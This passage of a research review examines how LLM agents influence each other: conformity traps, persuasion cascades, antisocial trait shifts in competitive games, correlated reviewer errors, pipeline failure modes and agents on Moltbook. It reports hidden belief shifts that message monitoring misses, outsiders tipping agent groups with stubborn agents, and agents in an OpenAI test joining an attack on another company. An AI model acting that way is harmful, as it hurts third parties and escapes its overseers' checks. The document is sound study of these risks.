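If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.66 after one chain and 0.56 after a second.

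Toxicity had the strongest attractors, which were close to zero. Instructions that left more freedom produced stronger attractors, so they were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Final text length depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. The result after a single step often predicted the final result poorly. In one setting, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

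Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but this is a weak finding because a slope below 1 is likely whenever a chain loses some information about its starting text. The attractors' strengths and positions are more informative, although a single position can mislead. For example, the positivity of texts from the two Llama models split into two clusters, and a fitted line can place the attractor between them.

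Each copy of the model started afresh, so the chains changed the text rather than the agents. Their endpoints mostly reflect the model's own tendencies, applied 50 times. Fine-tuned models, for instance, generally had stronger attractors for toxicity than their base models. In Kovač and colleagues' later study, the chains of retrained models behaved similarly when they moved towards one point on the political scale, wherever they started. GPT-4o-mini's successors, by contrast, moved towards what was in their context and away from what they did alone.

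### Games in which agents see each other's moves

Agents in a group influence each other, so it is hard to tell who followed whom. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, addressed this by controlling which agents could observe which. Ten copies of a small Qwen2.5 model played 20 rounds of a game without exchanging messages. Each agent always saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added as many as 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past moves.

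To test whether agents respond to the peers they observe, a property called behavioural coupling, Ilami and Heydari fitted the equation

change in move = c + b_obs · O + b_non · N + b_own · (own last move),

where O is the average last move of the peers an agent observes and N is the average last move of the agents it doesn't observe. The second average is the control. If the whole group is shifting for some other reason, an agent should follow both averages equally.

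The six games reward different behaviour. In the stag hunt, everyone gets 20 points if all ten agents choose stag, but if anyone chooses hare, those who chose stag get nothing. Choosing hare always earns 12 points. In sum-guessing, the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden number. In the two public-goods games, agents decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a common pool or project. In the exploration game, they choose between a safe option and an unknown one. In the bar game, agents who go out score well only if fewer than seven go. The last two columns give the group's total score over the game. These totals are not comparable across games.

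| Game | b_obs | b_non | Group's score, no links | Group's score, all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.66 | −0.04 | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Sum-guessing | 0.49 | 0.14 | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 0.49 | 0.10 | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Public goods | 0.38 | about 0 | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Exploration | 0.16 | 0.07 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Bar | −0.10 | −0.46 | 192 | 125 |

The 0.66 means that if all the peers an agent observes had chosen stag instead of hare, the agent would be 66 percentage points more likely to choose stag. Seeing a peer's individual moves had an effect beyond the information those moves gave about the group. Stag is rewarded only if everyone else chooses it, so a rational player would care how many agents had chosen hare, but the anonymous summary already reported that number. A player who cared only about the number would have given observed and unobserved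 agents the same weight, whereas these agents hardly responded to the unobserved ones.

Sum-guessing provides even better evidence of imitation. Only the total matters, and every agent learns whether the last total was too high or too low. An agent that sees its peers guess high has reason to guess lower to compensate, but these agents moved their guesses towards those of their peers.

Ilami and Heydari interpret the −0.10 in the bar game as avoidance, which the game rewards. The control suggests another interpretation. Every agent knew the total attendance, so agents may have avoided the crowd as a whole while still copying the peers they could see. If an agent observes half of the others and reacts to the whole crowd, b_obs and b_non should both include the same reaction to the crowd. Subtracting b_non from b_obs then leaves a movement of about 0.35 towards observed peers. Under this interpretation,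 the agents imitated observed peers in all six games.

### When observation helps

Copying can improve a group's results when the copied behaviour is good. In the exploration game, the unknown option pays 16 after costs, and the safe one pays 10. If all ten agents chose the unknown option in every round, the group would score about 2,053 at the discount rate that Ilami and Heydari used. The group reached 89% of that score with no links and 99% with all 90 links. The summary already included the best reward anyone had found, so the extra gain probably came from watching others choose the better option rather than from learning that it was better. The improvement was also statistically significant in sum-guessing, but not in the stag hunt.

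In the public-goods game, the same tendency did harm. The game multiplies the pool by five and splits it among the ten agents, so each contributed token returns half a token to its owner and five tokens to the group. The group's scores imply that agents contributed about 13 tokens on average with no links and fewer than six with all the links. Observation spread low contributions, though it could in principle have spread high ones.

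The arrangement of links mattered mainly in the three games where observation was harmful. With 40 links, the worst arrangement was two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge, which scored 13% to 33% below the best. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad habits became established within each group, with little outside influence to correct them. They tested only one small model, and they used pilot runs to choose game settings in which information could make a difference. The effects may therefore be larger than in games chosen at random.

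These agents saw only moves, but a full trajectory can also show an agent how to do something. For example, Zhao and Yu's teacher model judged a student's steps better when it had a successful trajectory in its context. Such a gain depends on the trajectory being good, and the one GPT-4o-mini's successors had was bad.

### Conformity and tipping points

If every agent copies the majority, a group can get stuck with an opinion that none of its members would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. In a typical simulation, 50 copies of one model each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one agent sees a list of the other agents' opinions and chooses which of the two to support. It has no memory and doesn't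 see its own earlier opinion.

Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures conformity and h measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbours and with an outside field.

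Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group tends to settle on it. If 90% of the agents start with the second opinion, however, an agent chooses the first only 8% of the time. The group stays at about m = −0.87, with 94% holding the opinion that the model is biased against. This trap exists only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

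h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. With a bias of 0.3, the group would return to the first opinion from any starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5-mini. In further simulations that started with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion, the formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed with that opinion from those that returned to the favoured one. For example, Gemma groups could remain stuck on the disfavoured opinion about how to classify gender, but always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

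An outsider can push a group into the trap by adding stubborn agents, which never change their opinion. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, the tipping point is in theory about 20 stubborn agents for 50 ordinary ones. If the outsider removes them after the group has tipped, the group keeps its new opinion. In an experiment with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50 on the gender question, and the change lasted after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. In the reported results for some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough.

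De Marzo and colleagues describe a trapped group as collectively misaligned, by which they mean it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start. Many of the pairs are political disputes or matters of taste, and the agents did not act on their opinions. The simulation also favours conformity, because an agent has no information except the list. Agents that could remember their own positions, give reasons or check facts might resist a majority better, or they might defend a bad position more firmly once they had adopted it.

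### Belief shifts that messages do not reveal

Counting declared opinions can miss changes that come before a declaration. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measured such changes with a probe, a fixed question that the researchers asked outside the conversation after every round. They placed agents in networks of 18 to 42 members modeled on real Twitter networks. One agent, or two with opposing positions, tried to persuade the others about a policy statement over ten rounds. The experiment covered 55 statements and four models from OpenAI and Google.

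The probe offers seven answers, from one end of the scale to the other, and uses the probability that the model assigns to each:

b = Σ pₖ (k − 1)/6, summed over k = 1 to 7.

Suppose an agent gives the neutral fourth answer a probability of 60% and the third answer 40%, so its score b is 0.43. Later it gives the fourth answer 60% and the fifth 40%, so b is 0.57. Its most likely answer is still the neutral one, but b has risen by more than 0.1, the smallest change the researchers counted as movement.

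Agents rarely said in their messages that their views had shifted, even when the probe detected a shift. The probe had typically detected a substantial shift before an agent began repeating a persuader's position, so monitoring only the messages would tend to catch the change late. Agents that merely passed on a persuader's position also influenced others, though less than the persuader did. These findings are correlational because the researchers did not randomly assign what each agent read.

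With one persuader, 53% of GPT-4o agents moved by at least 0.1 towards the persuader and ended on its side. With two persuaders, average scores stayed closer to the answer the model gave without context. Here too, the model's default had more influence when the context did not consistently favour one side.

The probe does not establish that an agent has lastingly changed its mind. The agent answers with its feed in context, so a feed full of arguments for one side could raise the probability of that side's answers without any stable change. The simulator also adds a description of each agent's views, based on its latest score, to the agent's prompt, so some of the persistence from round to round comes from the experiment's design. Asking the question again with an empty feed and the original description would separate this persistence from the effect of the messages.

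### Antisocial traits in competitive games

An agent's general traits can shift along with its opinion on one question. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five-round social dilemmas, in which an agent can gain by betraying the others. The agents exchanged messages before each decision. The researchers gave one agent a default prompt that called it a competitive game player, and tested its traits before and after with yes-or-no questions. In some games, its two opponents had the same prompt. In others, one opponent was told to value cooperation and the other to win by any means, including deception.

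The table gives the percentage-point change in the score for Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others. The last two columns are for games in which the researchers added a reminder before every turn.

| Model | Default opponents | One benevolent and one malicious opponent | Default prompt repeated | Default prompt and trait statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
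| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Chang and colleagues call the effect misalignment contagion, but the scores of DeepSeek's model also rose when no agent had malicious instructions. That part of the change may come from playing a competitive game rather than from the influence of malicious agents. The difference between the first two columns better measures the opponents' effect. It is 30 points for Llama, 11 for DeepSeek, and about one for the other two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cooperative on four of the six prosocial traits.

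Repeating the default prompt usually made the problem worse. Chang and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves out traits the model already had, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the prompt describes the agent as competitive, so repeating it reinforces competitiveness. To fix this, they identified the traits a model showed strongly before the game and added statements expressing them to the reminder, such as that kindness and respect are important.

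The remedy largely prevented the antisocial shift in DeepSeek, though Llama's agreement that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points. But the added statements came from the same dataset as the test questions, so a model that has just read that kindness is important may agree with similar statements without playing any differently. A test of whether agents kept their promises in the game would be more convincing.

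### Telling the causes apart

An agent that starts to behave like the one it observes may be imitating it, using information gained from watching it, or confused about the goal. None of these experiments was designed to distinguish between these explanations, but with small changes they could. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the experiment | If the agent imitates | If it uses information | If it is confused about its goal |
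|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it that the other agent had a different goal | Still follows | Follows only where the actions are still informative | Stops following |
| Tell it that the other agent acted at random | Still follows | Stops following | Probably stops following |
| Give it directly all the facts that the other agent's actions reveal | Still follows | Gives no extra weight to the other agent's actions | Still follows |
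| Restate its own goal before each action | Still follows | Still follows where this serves the goal | Stops following |

Ilami and Heydari's summaries nearly give agents the facts directly, which is why their results favour imitation. Chang and colleagues' repeated prompt restates the goal poorly, because it also repeats the cue to compete. De Marzo and colleagues' lists of opinions cannot distinguish between the explanations, since their agents had no goal and no facts to learn.

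Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning was the clearest case of an agent noticing its own error in Menon and colleagues' reversal test. In one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate, and set out to sell all its high-emission stocks. Without reasoning, the same model kept buying them and ranked its options by growth, as its old goal required. This suggests that the model was confused about its goal, although a written explanation may not reflect what caused the choice.

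A researcher could separate the effect of the messages from that of the holdings by giving a successor model either GPT-4o-mini's messages with a fresh portfolio or GPT-4o-mini's portfolio without the messages. If the successor drifts only with the messages, it is responding to the other agent, whereas if it drifts only with the portfolio, it has failed to correct the holdings it inherited.

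## Tests of multi-agent pipelines and how they fail

In a multi-agent pipeline, mistakes travel along the same route as good work, and so do changes in how the agents behave.

### From a planner to a shared memory

Suppose a company asks a pipeline which of three suppliers delivers fastest. A planner divides the request into three searches and a comparison. A worker finds delivery records for suppliers A and B, which show average delivery times of six and five days. It finds no records for supplier C, but C's website promises delivery in four days, so the worker puts "4 days" in its results table. A reviewer checks that the table is complete and the comparison is correct, then approves it. The pipeline recommends C and saves the table to shared memory.

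The worker introduced the error, though the planner made it more likely by asking for delivery times without specifying measured ones. The reviewer couldn't see that one number came from an advertisement. In memory, that number looks just like the two from records, so an agent planning next year's orders will probably treat it as a fact. *Dittany* (2026), which proposes a way to repair failed runs, describes this pattern, in which an intermediate result looks plausible but lacks support and a later agent builds a well-formed answer on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a real case in a pipeline of forecasting agents, where the later stages committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence.

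A changed habit can enter the pipeline the same way. Suppose later workers read the approved table as an example of acceptable work. It lists no sources, so they stop listing sources too, even on tasks that have nothing to do with suppliers. Correcting C's delivery time would not make them start again. The missing sources are drift, rather than an error like the wrong delivery time, because the same workers used to list them.

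### How errors add up

If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

For the task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A pipeline can fail 40% of the time even if none of its agents drift.

If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors at each step and the worker fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1% and the task succeeds 90% of the time. With three reviewers who each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of errors get past all of them, and the task succeeds 99.6% of the time. But if all three miss the same 20%, the second and third reviewers add nothing.

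Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the mistake is in a document they all trust, and that each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall. Together, the three miss

10% + 90% × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

A hundred such reviewers would still miss 10%.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

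Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far model judges share their errors. The average correlation between the errors of two judges in their main set of ten was 0.21, and they estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same answer. For n judges with an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

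n / (1 + (n − 1) r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, or about 4.8, so even a very large panel of such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, a correlation of 0.21 raises the share that all three miss from 0.8% to 3.5% in one simple model of how they share mistakes and 5.4% in another.

The correlation was even higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. Using a better reviewer from another company therefore gives less protection than it might seem to. Shared errors also affect which system appears better. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when Hossain and colleagues ignored the shared errors.

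Judges of different designs share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models sold specifically as judges. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors. The cause might be shared training or a rubric that every judge reads too literally, and the data could not separate the two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more dramatic correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These exaggerate how much the models' reasoning has in common, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

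Judges may also favour outputs that resemble their own, as a Llama model did with summaries in Schaffelder and Gatt's tests. A reviewer running on the same model as the worker could therefore approve work partly because it is familiar. But a preference between summaries is weak evidence of how many factual errors such a reviewer would miss.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make pipelines reliable by running each step several times and taking the consensus. This should correct mistakes that vary from run to run, but it requires more computation and cannot remove a mistake that most of the runs make. Letting the agents discuss their answers first may make such shared mistakes more likely. On another question in the forecasting study, criticism from peers led the group to abandon a correct minority view, much as conformity kept groups of agents on an opinion they would not otherwise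 have chosen.

A check that uses different information is often more useful than another reader of the same text. In the supplier example, a program that rejects any delivery time without a record number would have caught the error, while three more reviewers reading the finished table probably would not have.

### How the layout changes the spread of errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts. In the independent layout, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised layout, agents debate with each other. In the centralised layout, a coordinator assigns the work and cross-checks the results. The hybrid layout adds direct messages between workers to the centralised one. They tested 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic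 on six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for every layout.

| Layout | Tasks solved | Task failures relative to a single agent | Additional turns | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | none | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 285% | 4.4 |
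| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 515% | 5.1 |

The best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in execution traces, of the additional work that coordination failures cause, not of how often tasks fail. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the 53.4% that a single agent failed.

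*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) provides a way to check this. If n agents each fail independently with probability p and any failure spoils the result, the whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. The failure rate could therefore grow at most fourfold in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, which had no more than four agents. It is also unclear what the factor of 17.2 measures, since independent agents exchange no messages and, by the researchers' count, had no coordination failures. In the study's regression, the factor did not significantly predict performance once the other measures were included.

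The type of task mattered much more than the average differences between layouts. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On a planning task in Minecraft, central coordination lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time. A single agent could craft an item in three turns. With several agents, one looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could see, and only the third did necessary work. Because the token budget was fixed, every message left fewer tokens for reasoning.

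The study's most robust finding was that adding agents generally stopped helping on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. Agents working alone left out facts they needed in 16% to 25% of cases. Central checking still reduced this error, which matters for handovers, to 8.3%. The hybrid layout had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% in the centralised layout.

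*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to point the other way. It models how a false claim spreads among agents with the equation

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

where s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold the claim at step t, A records which agents read which, I is the identity matrix, β is the strength of transmission along a link, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim. The claim spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of A, measures how well connected the group is.

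For five agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 4, and if four of them communicate only through the fifth, it is 2. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the claim spreads in the first group, where βρ(A) = 0.4 is above δ, and dies out in the second, where βρ(A) = 0.2 is below it. In the actual runs, however, errors spread quickly through hubs and more slowly in the decentralised layout. This is consistent with the equation because the paper fits β separately for each layout, but the separate fits also mean that the wiring alone is not enough to predict the spread.

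The two studies probably differ in what the central agent does. The coordinator in the experiment by Kim and colleagues compares the workers' results before using them, so it can stop an error. A hub that only forwards what it receives, or makes a mistake itself, exposes every other agent to the error at once. If a developer adds a coordinator that can't check anything, errors may spread faster and the system may take nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

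### Failures in execution traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Experts labelled 150 traces with high agreement (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent repeats finished steps. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification. The rest are failures of verification, such as stopping early or approving a wrong result. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled most of a set of more than 1,600 traces.

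The two failure types closest to drift are task derailment, at 7.4% of failures, and loss of conversation history, at 2.8%. Together they make up about a tenth of failures, which may overstate the role of drift, because an agent can misunderstand a task from its first message. But the traces come from single tasks on models from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about a pipeline that has been running for months. The labels also describe what went wrong in a run without comparing the agent to an earlier reference.

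A label doesn't establish a cause either. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. The model apparently repeated steps as part of exploring a problem. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that most failures were silent (the run finished normally with a wrong answer) and that model judges disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact.

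Counterfactual replay gives better evidence of a cause. A developer corrects one step in a failed trace and runs the rest again, and if the task now succeeds, that step mattered. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), the AgenTracer system used such replays, along with planted faults, to train an 8-billion-parameter model that finds the responsible step. Replay requires at least one additional partial run for each suspect step.

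The same idea can separate drift from a plain design fault:

| What the developer finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A fresh pipeline fails the same task just as often | Design fault, or a model too weak for the task |
| Only agents with a long history fail, and clearing their context fixes it | Drift through context |
| Clearing the context does not help, but clearing the shared memory does | A stored error or habit |
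| Neither helps, though the pipeline once passed the same test | A changed model, tool or data source |

*MASLab* (2025) describes a design fault in the AgentVerse framework, which requires a model to name a set number of agents in a strict format before work begins. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the paper attributes between 22% and 57% of AgentVerse's errors to broken formatting, depending on the benchmark. Monitoring for gradual change would not detect this fault, because it is present from the first run. The remedy is a simpler format or a program that tolerates formatting errors.

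Cemri and colleagues also tested repairs to the design. ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company, solved 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Better prompts raised this to 34.4%, and a new layout raised it to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, and if the test was that small, the difference between the two repairs could easily be due to chance.

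### Simulated drift over hundreds of interactions

Claims about slow drift in long-running pipelines often rely on *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which distinguishes three kinds. In semantic drift, an agent's outputs move away from the original intent, as when a financial analyst agent gradually writes more about opportunities than risks. In coordination drift, agents work together less well, for example because a router favours some of them. In behavioural drift, agents adopt strategies they didn't have at the start, such as keeping intermediate results in the chat history rather than in a memory tool.

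To measure all three, Rath proposes an Agent Stability Index that compares recent behaviour with an agent's first 20 interactions:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B.

C stands for response consistency, T for tool use, I for coordination between agents, and B for behavioural boundaries such as output length and how often people have to step in. Each is the average of three measurements scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and an alarm sounds if it stays below 0.75 for three windows.

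The main result is a 42% relative fall in task success, from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, a difference of 37 percentage points. Nearly half of the agents showed semantic drift by 600 interactions.

These numbers all come from simulation. The methods section describes all 847 workflows as simulated, with agents modelled on the characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models and synthetic labels for correct answers. Some of the paper's wording obscures this, including a statement that the data derive from enterprise applications in financial services. How fast the simulated agents drift depends on the assumptions built into the simulation, and Rath promised to release the code and parameters later. The reported significance levels (p < 0.001) don't make the results better evidence about real agents, since a simulation can produce any number of workflows. The paper is a source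 of hypotheses about drift, but its percentages should not be treated as estimates of how much real agents drift.

The index could still be useful on real data, but it has problems of its own. If coordination between agents broke down completely and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so the breakdown would not trigger an alert. An agent that found a better way to do its job would lower the index just as a deteriorating one would. The index also includes the rate of human intervention, so the finding that systems with a low index needed three times as many interventions is partly circular.

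Rath's three remedies are also only simulated: periodically summarising old history, sending work to agents that have drifted less and resetting the others, and adding examples of early behaviour to the prompt. Over 200 interactions, the index fell from 0.94 to 0.67 without the remedies and to 0.89 with all three. Using all three took 23% more computation and 9% more time.

In *Mimosa Framework*, Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried a related remedy with live models. They argue that an agent loses track of its task as its context fills up, so they divide scientific work among agents that each have a short context. A judge model scores each attempt, and the system uses the score to revise how it divides the work. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system solved 43.1% of the tasks in ScienceAgentBench, more than a single agent or a fixed set of agents did, but other models benefited less consistently.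 The study measured task success but not drift, and the repeated revisions may account for some of the gain. Kim and colleagues' planning results also give reason for caution about splitting work whose steps depend closely on each other.

### Binding drift in live tool use

*Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) provides better evidence of drift, from about 40,000 live calls to eight models from Amazon, Meta and Anthropic. An agent's binding is its choice of which item to act on, such as an account, person or meeting. In binding drift, an agent starts with the right item and later acts on a different one. For example, a calendar has four meetings called "Weekly Sync". The user asks for the customer-facing one and then says "reschedule that meeting" and "cancel it", but the agent cancels one of the others.

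The agents drifted in 18% of the workflows they had started correctly. In workflows with at least three scored actions, the share of actions on the wrong item rose from 3% for the first two actions to 28% for the third. That group seems to contain only 16 different workflows, run on eight models, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The tests used single agents on short synthetic tasks designed to cause confusion, but the same problem arises in a pipeline whenever one agent writes "the account" and another has to work out which account that refers to.

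An obvious remedy is to lock the first choice and reuse it in every later step. The lock eliminated drift. It also makes an initial mistake permanent, so the researchers tested what happens after one by planting a wrong item in the agent's history before it began. They compared the lock with a recheck, in which a model gets only the user's original request and the list of candidates, and overrides the agent if it disagrees. The table covers 1,280 runs for each defence:

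| Defence | Actions on the wrong item | Unnecessary questions to the user | Successful workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Recheck by the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Recheck by a small Amazon model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Recheck against the known answer | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that an increase follows from the design, but its size varied by model, from 1.8 times for Amazon's Nova Micro to 8.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The system prompt also told agents not to switch items silently, which may have made them more likely to obey the lock.

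Whether a lock is worthwhile depends on how often the first choice is wrong. After a planted mistake, the lock added about 1.4 wrong actions per workflow. After a correct start, it prevented drift in 18% of workflows, which is 0.18 wrong actions per workflow if each drifting workflow has just one. On these figures, the lock reduces the total only if the first choice is wrong less than about 11% of the time. In an earlier study of single actions, the same researchers found that agents chose the wrong item 24% to 26% of the time. The calculation is rough because it combines planted and natural mistakes, but it suggests that a lock is risky on tasks as ambiguous as those.

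The recheck cut wrong actions by 71% even when the same model did the checking. This is probably because the checker's input didn't include the wrong item from the history, so that item couldn't lead it to repeat the mistake. Withholding the earlier agents' conclusions from a reviewer may do more to prevent this kind of error than choosing a different model.

The recheck by the small model added one cheap call and about 0.3 seconds to each action. A more serious drawback was that the agents asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions, and slightly fewer workflows succeeded than with no defence. Some of those questions may have been reasonable, since the planted history contradicted the request. The researchers recommend rechecking before high-risk actions, which would limit the interruptions to steps such as cancelling a meeting or emailing a customer, where a wrong binding also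 does the most damage. In workflows that ended with an email to an account's owner, an agent with the wrong account would correctly look up that account's owner and write to the wrong person.

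## Field observations of agents that read each other's messages

Agents in the field are harder to study than those in the experiments described so far, which researchers set up and could run again. But agents in the field read far more of each other's text. Two well-documented cases from 2026 suggest different conclusions. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one large study found that agents hardly changed after answering each other's posts. In a security test at OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company after reading about it on a message board the agents had set up themselves.

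### Moltbook

Moltbook, a site where only AI agents are supposed to write, opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate its owner's applications. The owner describes the agent's persona in a text file. OpenClaw wakes the agent at intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to write something. Other agents' posts then enter its context, so Moltbook is a very large but uncontrolled trial of context conditioning.

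To find out whether agents adapt to each other, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, collected 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 if the posts mean nearly the same thing. For every agent with at least ten posts, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier and later halves of its posts and calculated

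drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average).

Drift was generally modest, and the most active agents drifted least. The agents didn't move in a common direction or towards the site-wide average.

This measure overstates drift when an agent has few posts, because averages of a few posts are noisy. If an agent never changes and its posts have an average similarity ρ to each other, comparing two averages of n posts gives a drift of roughly

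1 − ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.3, that is 0.32 for an agent with ten posts and 0.04 for one with 100. Active agents may therefore appear steady partly because of how drift is calculated, but the bias also means true drift was probably even smaller than measured.

The most direct test of influence looked at agents that had commented on a post. Li, Li and Zhou compared the agent's next 20 posts with its previous 20:

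influence = (average similarity of later posts to the target) − (average similarity of earlier posts to the target).

They made the same calculation for random posts from the same day, to account for topics the whole site was discussing. The influence was close to zero on average and hardly differed from the random baseline. Votes had no visible effect either. An agent's next ten posts were no more similar to its best-rated recent posts than to its worst-rated ones, and randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same distribution. Both results also held when they compared wording.

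These tests could miss some kinds of influence. An agent may have read the random baseline post too. Averages can also hide strong effects on a few agents. If one comment in 20 were followed by a shift of 0.2, the average shift would be only 0.01. And an agent could pick up a habit, such as skipping a check, without changing what it writes about.

### Norms and rewards in a larger dataset

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) found more signs of adaptation. It combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts from 27 January to 28 February. In 130 of the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, a language model judge found at least one group of posts with a clear shared pattern.

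Agents also objected when others broke these patterns. On 9 February, orders to create a digital token made up 96% of the day's posts. Outside the communities devoted to such tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the orders, and 305 of them were complaints. Some of the complaints came from communities that had received no token orders, so these agents or their owners had evidently responded to what others were posting. But a complaint about spam is a response to information and doesn't show that the agent itself has changed.

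A shared pattern is also weak evidence of influence. Agents may write alike because they read the same community description, use the same template or run on the same model.

The strongest claim in *MoltNet* is that rewards make agents drift from their personas. For 9,214 agents, the researchers compared the agent's persona description with its posts from before and after its best-rated post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and the posts of 71% of the agents became less similar to their descriptions. Unlike the tests by Li, Li and Zhou, this comparison has no baseline for what would have happened without the reward.

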